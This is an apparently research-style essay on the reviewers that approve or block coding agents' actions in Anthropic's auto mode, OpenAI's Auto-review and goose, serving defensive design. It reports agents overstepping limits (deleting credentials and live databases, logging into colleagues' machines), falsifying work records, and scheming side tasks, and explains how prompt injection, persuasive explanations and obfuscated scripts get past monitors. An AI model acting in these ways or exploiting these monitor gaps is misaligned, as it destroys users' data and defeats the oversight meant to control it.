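The definition does not depend on whether the agent causes damage or completes the task. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old configuration file that holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of four coding agents deleted the configuration file. They also removed rubbish as the user had asked, so a test that only checked for the rubbish would have passed them. Qu and colleagues also cite comparable losses outside tests. In 2025, an agent from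 the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, another agent, running in the code editor Cursor, erased the live database of the company PocketOS, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

Overeager behaviour is also fairly easy to provoke. *SNARE* (2026) generates tests for it by combining 24 patterns of overeager behaviour with otherwise harmless tasks. Across several agents and models, 19.5% of these tasks triggered it. Ordinary tasks probably trigger it less often, because they aren't designed to.

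A trusting reviewer approves such actions because it checks whether they serve the user's goal. Almost any step an agent takes in good faith does, so this check rules out very little. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

Users seldom state the limits of what they have authorized. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of those broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked for outdated experiment files to be removed but didn't say whose. The agent proposed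 deleting another user's files, and the reviewer approved. Overall, the three products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions.

The researchers took their tasks from a benchmark that leaves the scope vague on purpose, and judged the actions by reference answers that the reviewers did not have. Some of these approvals are therefore better described as failures of the request than of the reviewer. But real requests are often just as vague ("clean up old branches" leaves unclear whether to include remote ones), and the reviewer still has to decide. Under the cooperative assumption, it accepts the agent's interpretation of whatever the request left open, while under the adversarial assumption it treats anything left open as not permitted, which will also stop some actions that the user would have allowed.

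A reviewer can also detect that permission is missing and still approve the action. Codex's reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same out-of-scope actions with the missing rules added to the requests. The reviewer rated 30 of the actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of those 30. For 15 of the 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope. That may be a sensible way to treat an agent's minor slips, but it also means the reviewer can approve deleting a colleague's files if the number of files is small. A designer who wants to require permission has to say so, or the reviewer may weigh it against convenience.

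### What a reviewer of single actions cannot catch

Some harmful actions never reach the reviewer, however good the list is. In the tidying example, an agent inside Codex's sandbox could delete the credentials file without Auto-review seeing the command. Claude Code would normally send that deletion to its reviewer, but Anthropic exempts most edits in the working directory because developers can inspect them through version control.

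Version control can't restore uncommitted work, so Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before a command that would discard them and shows the reviewer what it found. Some edits are harmless until something runs them. For example, a changed build script might send a password to an outside server the next time the project is built. Anthropic's reviewer looks for such changes when the agent commits or pushes them, before the script runs on a shared system.

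Harm can also build up over steps that are each acceptable. An agent that deletes one old backup a day never proposes a mass deletion, yet after a month there may be no backups left. OpenAI saw this kind of problem with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. Each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it and alert the user.

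When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. One miss was the command to kill every process on a pod. In another, the model had lost access to a resource and began logging in to other machines, and it tried to log in to some that belonged to other employees. Rules about other people's resources are meant to catch such actions, so watching the whole session does not replace checking single actions.

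A reviewer can cover part of this gap if it sees what the agent did earlier. Anthropic's reviewer treats a chain of commands as one action, and when an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script. Claude Code also reviews the full record of a delegated task when the agent given the task finishes. By then the actions have already run, so the reviewer can only attach a warning to the result. Reviewing a longer stretch of work reveals more about where the work is heading but leaves less time to intervene.

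No list of forbidden actions covers work that is subtly wrong. If an agent writes an invoicing function that rounds in the wrong direction, every command it ran may have been safe and authorised. Anthropic does block a related case, in which an agent deletes or disables a test that guards a security feature, because the problem is visible in the edit itself. An ordinary logic error is harder to see, and finding it takes tests and code review. An agent can stay within its permissions and still fail many of its tasks. In the runs where Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope in full, Qwen Code proposed no out-of-scope actions, but only 49% of its tasks ended in the correct state, partly because it left tasks unfinished after the reviewer denied attempts to write to its memory files.

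Even a single command can do more than its text suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that were exactly what the user had asked for, and auto mode allowed both. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. The other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. The deployment tool was a compiled program, so a reviewer could not easily read its harmful instruction. A reviewer with a report of each command's changes blocked both, and the agent then finished each task safely.

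## Choosing what evidence the reviewer sees

The reviewer that blocked the harmful deployment and the harmful database update had a report of what each command changed, which auto mode lacked. But more evidence does not always improve a reviewer. Most of the text in a session comes from the agent, or from files and web pages the agent has read, and under the adversarial assumption some of it may be there to win approval. Showing the reviewer more of this text gives it more context but also exposes it to more of the agent's influence.

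The parts of a session differ in who can write them. The user writes the user messages, and the agent writes its own messages and commands. The agent's commands are better evidence than its messages, because the computer runs a command as written even if the agent describes it falsely. Tool outputs, the text returned when a command runs or a page loads, can come from anyone who can edit a file or publish a website.

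### What auto mode and Auto-review show their reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different evidence. The table shows what each reviewer sees. For auto mode, it covers the review requests that Claude Code itself sends, not reviews that run on Anthropic's servers.

| Part of the session | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
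| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |
| Commands and other tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones |
| Facts from separate checks | Some, from Claude Code | Some, from the reviewer's own read-only checks |

Auto mode also removes the agent's short description of each command, because Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge what the agent did, not what it said. It removes tool outputs because they are the main route for planted instructions. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's credentials to a web address "for validation", and proposes to do so. The reviewer can still block the upload without seeing the file.

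Without tool outputs, the reviewer loses provenance, meaning knowledge of where something in a command came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against prompt injection.

Sometimes the agent can put a fact the reviewer is missing into the command itself. For example, a deletion command may name its target through a variable whose value the reviewer has never seen. Anthropic's rules block such a command when it would force-delete a whole folder. The agent can then resubmit it with the full path written out, so the reviewer can judge the actual target.

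Auto-review's reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request. According to OpenAI, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. If the agent had listed the jobs on the cluster, this reviewer could find abc123 in the list, perhaps with the owner's name beside it, and approve a cancellation that auto mode's reviewer would have to block. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it seldom does. But the transcript can also expose the reviewer to text planted in tool outputs and to anything the agent says in its updates.

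OpenAI concluded from its work on code review that a reviewer needs to search the whole repository and run code. Most earlier attempts gave the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding text. This was the fastest method, but it often missed how a change affected the rest of the codebase. A code reviewer can use the wider context more safely than a reviewer of actions can, because it can usually assume that the author is sincere.

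Hiding tool outputs also makes the reviewer's mistakes less likely to coincide with those of other defences. Anthropic scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them and warns the agent about anything suspicious. An injection therefore has to get past the scan, redirect the agent and produce an action that the reviewer accepts. Suppose the scan misses 10% of injections, all of these redirect the agent, and the reviewer on its own would allow 10% of the resulting actions. Then 1% of injections succeed if the two failures are independent, but 10% succeed if every injection that fools the scan also fools the reviewer. A reviewer that never reads the planted text can still miss the same attacks as the scan, but the text cannot mislead it directly.

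### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic tried other selections before settling on user messages and tool calls. When it added the agent's messages and tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on the set of real overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer transcript being harder to read and giving the agent's framing more influence over the decision. Because Anthropic added both kinds of text together, the comparison can't separate these two effects. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and with only 52 actions in the set, a small drop could be due to chance.

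The reviewer that saw only tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Changing its threshold could not have fixed this. For example, two sessions might have identical tool calls, both ending in a command that overwrites a branch's history, where the user requested the overwrite in one session and the agent decided on it alone in the other. A reviewer that sees only the calls has the same evidence in both sessions, so over many such pairs it will block the same share of safe and unsafe actions. Its recall then equals its false-positive rate, which makes its d′ zero.

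For pairs like these, the reviewer can prevent every miss only by also blocking the command for every user who wants it. The low miss rate probably came at least partly from blocking more actions overall, though Anthropic does not report the false-positive rate that would confirm this. The user's messages distinguish the two sessions, so they are hard to withhold from any reviewer that has to judge authorisation.

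### Facts the agent did not write

After outside testers got attacks past the reviewer, Anthropic gave it back some context by August 2026, mainly the repository's state and visibility and rules for handling data. Anthropic says the reviewer then missed fewer such attacks.

The check for uncommitted changes described earlier shows how this can work without exposing the reviewer to the agent's prose. Claude Code runs the check, git status, itself. If the agent had run it, Claude Code would have removed the output. The report includes files that version control has never recorded, even if the repository's settings would normally leave them out, so those settings cannot hide work that the command would destroy. The report can still contain a few words the agent chose, such as file names, but far fewer than a transcript would.

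A repository's visibility is harder to establish. In August Anthropic announced that auto mode checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. According to Anthropic's current guide to configuring auto mode, the reviewer treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise, or something the reviewer can read, such as the user's own message, shows that it is public. If the agent looks up the visibility, the answer does not reach a reviewer that Claude Code itself has called. That reviewer may then treat a public repository as private, although its rules against pushing secrets apply to both.

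Organisations can also supply their own facts. A script that runs after a tool call can attach a note to the result, and the reviewer reads the note as information from the application. In the earlier example, a script could restore the missing provenance by looking up who owns job abc123 and recording the answer.

Anthropic also limits where the reviewer's configuration can come from. Users can list the servers and repositories they trust, but the reviewer ignores any such list in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own approval rules. The reviewer does read CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that projects commonly include, so users have a reason to read that file before opening an unfamiliar repository in auto mode.

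OpenAI's Codex has a separate channel for the user's approval. After a denial, the user can pick the blocked action from a list and approve it for one retry. Codex then inserts a marker for that exact action into what the reviewer reads. Since Codex writes the marker, the reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's claim that the user agreed. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy forbids the action outright.

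Evidence can also get lost or altered during a session. Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's memory, and the shortened version may omit a user's instruction not to push code. Anthropic therefore advises users to set a fixed rule for any limit that has to hold. Anthropic also has the reviewer block attempts to write to saved session transcripts, including the lines that Claude Code adds for its own checks. The OpenAI agents that falsified records of their work in July 2026 show why a designer would want this protection.

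### Why the reviewer needs a fresh context

A designer could ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether its next action is safe, instead of assembling evidence for a separate reviewer. This is simple to build and needs little extra computation, because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that it makes the model more lenient.

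The researchers had the model rate the same action in three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other two, it appeared to be the model's own work, either because it was in one of the model's earlier turns or because the model wrote and rated it in the same response. The actions included fixes for real software problems, code that was insecure because the model had followed planted comments, and simulated office work in which the model could leak confidential documents.

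Each software fix either passed or failed the project's tests, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in one response.

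If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures convert into the d′ used for the reviewers above:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

This gives a d′ of about 3.3 in the fresh context, 2.0 for the earlier turn and 1.7 for the single response. The conversion is rough, but it shows that the model was worse at telling good fixes from bad ones outside the fresh context. Its ratings of bad fixes rose more than its ratings of good ones, and a stricter threshold cannot correct this.

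Some of the other changes were extreme. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code that followed a prompt injection when the code appeared to be its own. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards harshness were five to ten times less common than large shifts towards leniency.

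Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. When the code appeared in a fresh context, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the same model, another model or nobody. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by adding a sentence such as "another model wrote this". Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help either.

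The bias is also easy to miss in testing. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the two formats that made them look like its own work. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on another model's recorded actions could conclude that it worked well, then deploy it to judge its own actions, where it does worse.

The remedy is to copy the action and the relevant transcript into a new conversation and present them as material to examine. In the baseline, GPT-5 was very good at judging its own fixes, so correcting this bias does not require a different model. A different model may still help with other problems, such as a command that the agent's model misunderstands both when writing it and when reviewing it.

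A reviewer with a fresh context cannot reuse the agent's computation. Auto mode makes up for some of this by reusing computation between its own two checks. Both read the same text apart from the final instruction, so the slower check can reuse nearly all of the quick one's work. Khullar and colleagues used short, fairly simple tasks and did not test long sessions, so it is uncertain how much a shared context would hurt in practice. But the bias appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, so a designer has reason to avoid a shared context even when the agent seems trustworthy.

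### Explanations can make a reviewer stricter

An agent's explanations can persuade a reviewer, but showing them also risks making the reviewer stricter, as Chen and colleagues found in their restaurant experiment. Each of the 19 tasks set several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of them or violated exactly one. The five reviewing models also saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed the violation.

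Chen and colleagues then varied the account of how the assistant had checked its choice. One version had no account, one had a four-step summary, and one had a walkthrough of every requirement. The fourth had the walkthrough plus a specific claim to have verified the requirement that the flawed recommendations violated. Three runs of each combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

Even an account that falsely claimed to have checked for an error did not make the models overlook it. The rise in false rejections from 58% to 96%, mentioned earlier, was for Alibaba's Qwen model. From no account to the most elaborate one, false rejections also rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax's model and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma. They rose much less for the two frontier models, from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers could not distinguish either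 trend from chance. Both frontier models come from Anthropic, so the experiment cannot show whether size, training or something else made them less affected.

In signal detection terms, the accounts led the models to reject on less evidence of a problem but left their discrimination about the same. Across the five models, the threshold (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while discrimination (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

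The extra caution prevented very few misses. Going from no account to a detailed one cut the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% and raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. With 500 flawed and 500 correct recommendations, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false rejections, which is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If the same rates held for an agent whose safe actions outnumber its unsafe ones by 49 to 1, a miss would have to do at least 735 times as much harm.

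Many of the false rejections occurred because the models could not tell which restaurant a review described. In half of the tests, the customer reviews did not name the restaurant, and the models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their false rejections in those tests. When the researchers added the names, the models stopped giving this reason, and the odds of a false rejection fell to about a third. But false rejections still rose with the length of the account, from 25% to 65% for Qwen. In many of the remaining cases, the models treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the recommendation had failed.

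A reviewer of actions should see the source of each piece of evidence, for example by having every tool output attached to the command that produced it. Organising the evidence can also help. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) arranges a monitor's context around what the agent did and the evidence for each step. This generally improved monitoring, though the gains varied with the model and the task, and some monitors got better at finding the relevant evidence but worse at interpreting the agent's decision.

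These results suggest that an agent's explanations can make a reviewer stricter as well as more lenient. An honest agent that describes its checks thoroughly may have more of its safe actions blocked, because every claim gives a suspicious reviewer another thing it cannot confirm. The five models were also told that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have contributed to these results.

The experiment doesn't show that explanations are harmless when the agent is dishonest. The reviewer could always see the evidence against each flawed recommendation, and the explanations followed a fixed template that nobody had tailored to persuade a particular reviewer. Whether a user consented to a command is often harder to check than whether a restaurant is cheap, and auto mode's reviewer most often went wrong on consent. An explanation is probably most persuasive when the reviewer has nothing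 to check it against. Keeping the agent's explanations but removing the tool outputs would therefore combine the disadvantages of both choices, since the reviewer would read many claims and could verify few of them.

### Reading the agent's reasoning separately

Some of an agent's plans do not show in any command but may appear in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without this text on runs in which agents could pursue a hidden side task. Access to the reasoning helped when the agent stated the side task there and its tool calls gave no sign of it. The researchers still made action-only monitoring their main method, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what the model is doing.

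Showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning would bring back the persuasion that Anthropic tried to remove. A separate monitor can read that reasoning with less risk if it can block actions but not approve them, because reassuring words in the reasoning then can't overturn the reviewer's refusal.

Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of unsafe actions and blocks 5% of safe ones, and the reasoning monitor misses 60% and blocks 1%. If an action runs only when both allow it, and their misses are independent, they miss 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%, of unsafe actions. Together they block at most 6% of safe actions. Even if an agent learned to make its reasoning always look innocent, the miss rate would rise only to the reviewer's 20%.

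The monitor may lose its value even if agents never learn this. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list the conditions that value depends on. The model has to need written reasoning for hard tasks and write it in readable language, and the reasoning has to reflect the computation behind the action. The monitor then has to recognise harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than it could from the actions alone.

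Several of these conditions are weakening. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. The model can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Developers can make monitoring even harder by penalising particular content in the reasoning during training, because a model may then stop mentioning a bad intention but still act on it.

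Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish how much a monitor still gains from seeing the agent's reasoning, which they call uplift. Developers can measure it by running the same monitor over the same sessions with and without the reasoning. If uplift falls towards zero, a monitor that sees the reasoning will catch little that an actions-only monitor would miss, and both will miss a plan that never shows in a command.

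## Writing the rules for what counts as authorised

Once a reviewer can see the user's messages and the agent's commands, it has to decide whether those messages permit the next command. Telling it to be suspicious does not help much, because the same command can be fine in one session and forbidden in another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each scenario keeps the operation identical and changes only the evidence of permission, for example by revoking the authority that had allowed it.

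Qwen3Guard, a model designed to recognise unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted operations in the test, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model given a written authorisation policy, classified all 160 correctly. A smaller model with the same policy blocked some permitted operations and allowed some forbidden ones, so written rules are not enough on their own.

### Auto mode's template

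Anthropic gives auto mode's reviewer a template of instructions. The instructions on how to work out what an action does and how to interpret the user's words are the same for every user. Users can change three parts of the template: the trusted environment, the block rules and the exceptions.

The template first has the reviewer judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface text. For example, if an agent writes a Python script that assembles a shell command, the reviewer must work out the command before allowing the script. The agent chose how to write the script, so a harmless-looking script is no evidence that the command is safe.

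The next part covers the user's intent. Whatever the user's prompt establishes is authorised, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix it.

This would be unworkable if the reviewer blocked every unauthorised action, because an agent chooses most of its steps itself. But the reviewer looks for the user's authorisation only after an action has matched a block rule. If an agent decides on its own to run the tests, no block rule matches and the tests run. Anthropic now sets out the order in four tiers:

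1. Hard block rules stop an action whatever the user has said.
2. Soft block rules stop an action unless one of the next two tiers clears it.
3. Exceptions clear actions that match a soft block rule but are harmless in practice.
4. Explicit user intent clears a remaining soft block if the user's message directly and specifically describes the exact action.

The reviewer considers the user's words last, when the danger they have to cover has already been identified. It therefore only has to decide whether the user asked for this deletion or this upload, not whether the user would be happy with the agent's work in general.

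The reviewer does not clear an action on the basis of a general permission, but it blocks every action that matches a general prohibition such as "don't push", even if the default rules allow that action. If the user says to wait for a review before deploying, only a later message from the user can lift that condition. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that the review has happened.

### The same deletion under two requests

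In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. It can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server (the "remote"), or on both. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Suppose the pattern matched three branches, called exp-login, exp-cache and exp-search. The table shows the template applied to the deletion twice, first with the original request and then with a request that names the branches.

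| Step | "Clean up old branches" | "Delete exp-login, exp-cache and exp-search from the remote" |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | Three branches disappear from the shared server | The same |
| What the agent chose | Remote branches over local ones, the meaning of "old", the three targets | Only how to write the command |
| Block rules | Match, because the deletion is destructive and irreversible | The same match |
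| Exceptions | None applies | None applies |
| User intent | The message names neither the deletion nor the targets | The message names the action, the place and every target |
| Verdict | Block | Allow |

The first step matters because people usually delete a remote branch with a form of the "git push" command. The command's text looks like an ordinary push, which the default exceptions allow, but they do not cover deleting a branch.

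The command, its effect and the matching block rule are the same in both columns, and only the user-intent rule changes the verdict. A message saying "you can delete branches" would not be enough because, according to Anthropic, naming the verb alone does not authorise the action. The message has to include the detail that makes the action dangerous, which here is the list of branches. If the agent added a fourth branch to the command, the user's message would no longer describe the exact action. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

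The written rules call for these verdicts, but a model may apply the rules imperfectly. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope in full, Claude Code's reviewer still made eight false blocks, three of them on deletions of remote branches. Their scope statements described the branches the agent could delete but didn't name each one, so the reviewer may have blocked those deletions because it expected explicit names.

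The user's own words can also strongly influence the reviewer's decision. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agent defences leave open, normally put the instruction for each test call in the agent's system prompt. When the study put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. A reviewer that gives user messages this much authority has to be sure that they come from the user.

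### What users and organisations can configure

The environment slot lists the repositories, storage buckets, domains and services that count as internal. It can also name places that need extra protection, like production servers or databases of personal data. Until someone names them, the reviewer relies on broad guesses, such as treating any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive.

Entries in all three slots are plain sentences, and Anthropic suggests writing them as you would describe your systems to a new engineer. An organisation could add a block rule against changing its billing tables, or an exception for deleting test databases that the agent rebuilds every night. Trusting a destination lets the agent send data there, but not delete things or use credentials there.

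Rules in plain language are easy to write badly, so Claude Code has a command that asks a model to look for custom rules that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to block safe actions. A user can also remove protection by accident, because a custom list replaces Anthropic's defaults unless it includes a marker that keeps them. For example, someone who writes a single hard block rule without the marker loses the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

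Claude Code can also draft the environment entries from the project's files and from the hosts and buckets in commands the agent ran in recent sessions. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. This saves work, but because the agent may be adversarial, the user should read the draft carefully. Otherwise, a server that the agent contacted on its own initiative could end up on the list of trusted destinations.

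Organisations can set rules centrally, and developers cannot delete them. But a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft block rule, because the reviewer applies exceptions after soft blocks. An organisation that wants a limit its developers cannot override has to use a hard block rule, or a permission rule that Claude Code enforces before the reviewer sees the action.

### Actions that no request can unlock

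Auto mode has one built-in hard block rule, which covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve this, even when the user asks for it. A user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

For this class of action, the reviewer no longer has to judge whether the user consented. That removes one source of error and also helps when an attacker or the agent has talked the user into agreeing. Such a rule is reasonable for exfiltration because nobody can recall data once it has left, whereas someone can often restore a deleted branch from a colleague's copy.

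The burden falls on users who have a good reason to send data out. The environment slot reduces this burden, because sending data to a destination on its trusted list does not count as exfiltration. The decision to trust a destination is then made in a settings file, before an agent is waiting for an answer.

A hard block on exfiltration is still an instruction to a model, so it works only if the model recognises the action as exfiltration. The 5.7% miss rate on artificial exfiltration attempts dates from before Anthropic announced hard blocks, but an unconditional rule would not have prevented misses where the reviewer failed to recognise that data was leaving. For a command that must never run, Anthropic recommends a permission rule that ordinary software checks before the reviewer sees the command. Such a rule does not depend on a model's judgement, but it matches only the forms of the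 command that its author wrote down.

### Weak evidence of consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred consent. It had found something in the session that looked like approval, but did not check whether that approval covered the damage the action could do.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the user had said "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared codebase, and cleaning one up can mean anything from fixing a typo to overwriting the branch's history. In another example, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the reviewer treated that single approval as general permission.

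Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions. It reported in March 2026 that it had found no wording that gained more than it cost, though it did not publish the figures. One likely reason is that users ask for actions they want in the same loose terms. In an invented example, 1,000 proposed actions match a soft block rule:

- Users wanted 900 of the actions, but they had asked for 300 of those only in loose terms.
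- Users did not want the other 100, but 40 of those followed requests that were just as loose.

A reviewer that requires exact terms blocks the 40 unwanted actions that a looser reviewer would allow, but it also blocks 300 actions that users wanted. Stricter wording only trades one kind of error for the other unless something else in the session distinguishes the wanted actions from the unwanted ones.

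Adding a second reviewer can have the same drawback. Jing and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples, then had a second model review every request it allowed. The second model vetoed the only incorrect approval, but also 171 correct ones.

More information about what the user permits does help. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions to the three products' reviewers, they added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, for example that the agent could delete only development files that belonged to a particular user and project. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published rates.

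| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | −0.2 → 3.5 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | −0.1 → 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | −0.3 → 2.9 |

Without the sentence, d′ was close to zero for all three reviewers, meaning they barely distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones. Adding it reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone could not do. The estimates are rough, since the Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions. The researchers also derived the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were always correct and complete, whereas real users will leave things out.

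A stronger model did not make up for a request that left out the user's limit. When the researchers switched to a stronger model and left the requests unchanged, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex's reviewer and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's own evaluations at detecting risk and discerning what the user intended. These findings are compatible, because a stronger model may understand the user's words better and still have no way to know a limit the user never mentioned.

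Stating the scope also changes what agents propose. In 384 complete reruns with the sentence added, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0% to 17.1%.

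An agent can ask the user for a missing limit, but auto mode makes this less likely at the start of a task because it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The user may then first learn that the request was too vague when an action is blocked. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often an agent would have to interrupt the user.

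Some researchers use a looser standard of consent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents against the user's "effective mandate", or what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. One of its tests is whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed to read everything the agent had changed. By this standard, a developer working alone might well have authorised the agent to delete old remote branches, while a member of a large team might not have.

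This is closer to how people give instructions, and it works well for grading a finished session. It is harder to apply before an action runs, because the reviewer has to imagine the user's reaction and the agent may have chosen an action that is easy to excuse. Anthropic's rule that the user must name the action will annoy some reasonable users, but the reviewer can check whether the text of a message names it.

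### How OpenAI and goose treat the user's request

OpenAI's Auto-review can approve actions that look risky if the user explicitly asked for them. Its reviewer rates each action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and must not match a rule that forbids them. The policy denies critical-risk actions.

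Under this scheme, the higher an action's risk rating, the more consent it needs. "Clean up old branches" would probably not be enough to authorise deleting the three branches if the reviewer rated the deletion as high risk, but it might be if the rating were medium, perhaps because a colleague has copies. This spares the user from spelling out minor actions, and the policy does not need a separate rule for every kind of damage. But a reviewer that underestimates the risk will also ask for too little consent. Auto mode separates risk from consent more sharply, because once a soft block rule matches and no exception applies, low risk does not make up for missing consent.

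After a denial, Codex users can approve the blocked action for one retry through the separate channel described earlier. OpenAI limits the approval to that exact action, so approving the deletion of exp-login would not cover deleting exp-cache. The retry also goes through Auto-review again.

This override avoids the problem of loose consent because the user approves a specific command rather than a description of a goal. It depends on the user reading the command, which people tend not to do when they see hundreds, but Auto-review's denials are rare, so a user can reasonably be expected to look closely at those few commands. In Claude Code, users can also choose a blocked action from a list and let the agent retry it, or state what they want in their next message.

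The guide to goose's adversary mode instead advises users to write their rules by asking what a rogue agent would try to do, yet, as noted earlier, it favours allowing actions. Its sample rules permit normal development work, including using Git. The reviewer sees the original task and recent messages, so it can consider what the user asked for, but the sample rules do not define how specific a request has to be.

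Under those rules, the agent that was told to "clean up old branches" could probably delete all three, because the command uses Git, stays within the project and serves the user's request. A rogue agent would have little reason to tidy up branches, so a rule-writer who thinks only of rogue agents is unlikely to forbid deleting them. The guide's advice suits a user who mainly fears theft and sabotage and wants few interruptions. It offers less protection from an overeager agent, although users can add stricter rules, such as a ban on changing files outside one folder.

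### When the reviewer gives no answer

A reviewer can also fail to give a usable decision because its model is overloaded, the request times out or the software cannot read its answer. The designer has to decide in advance whether the action then runs ("failing open") or does not ("failing closed").

The adversary mode in goose fails open. Codex fails closed if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or read the answer. It also blocks the action if the review times out, but tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

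Claude Code also fails closed in most cases. As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, it blocked an action if the reviewer's answer was unreadable, and told the agent to wait and retry if the reviewer's model was overloaded. If the conversation was too long for the reviewer to read, Claude Code asked the user to decide, or ended the run if no user was present. File reads, searches and edits in the working directory still worked in all these cases because they did not need the reviewer. Reviews that now run on Anthropic's servers also fail closed, and Claude Code can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

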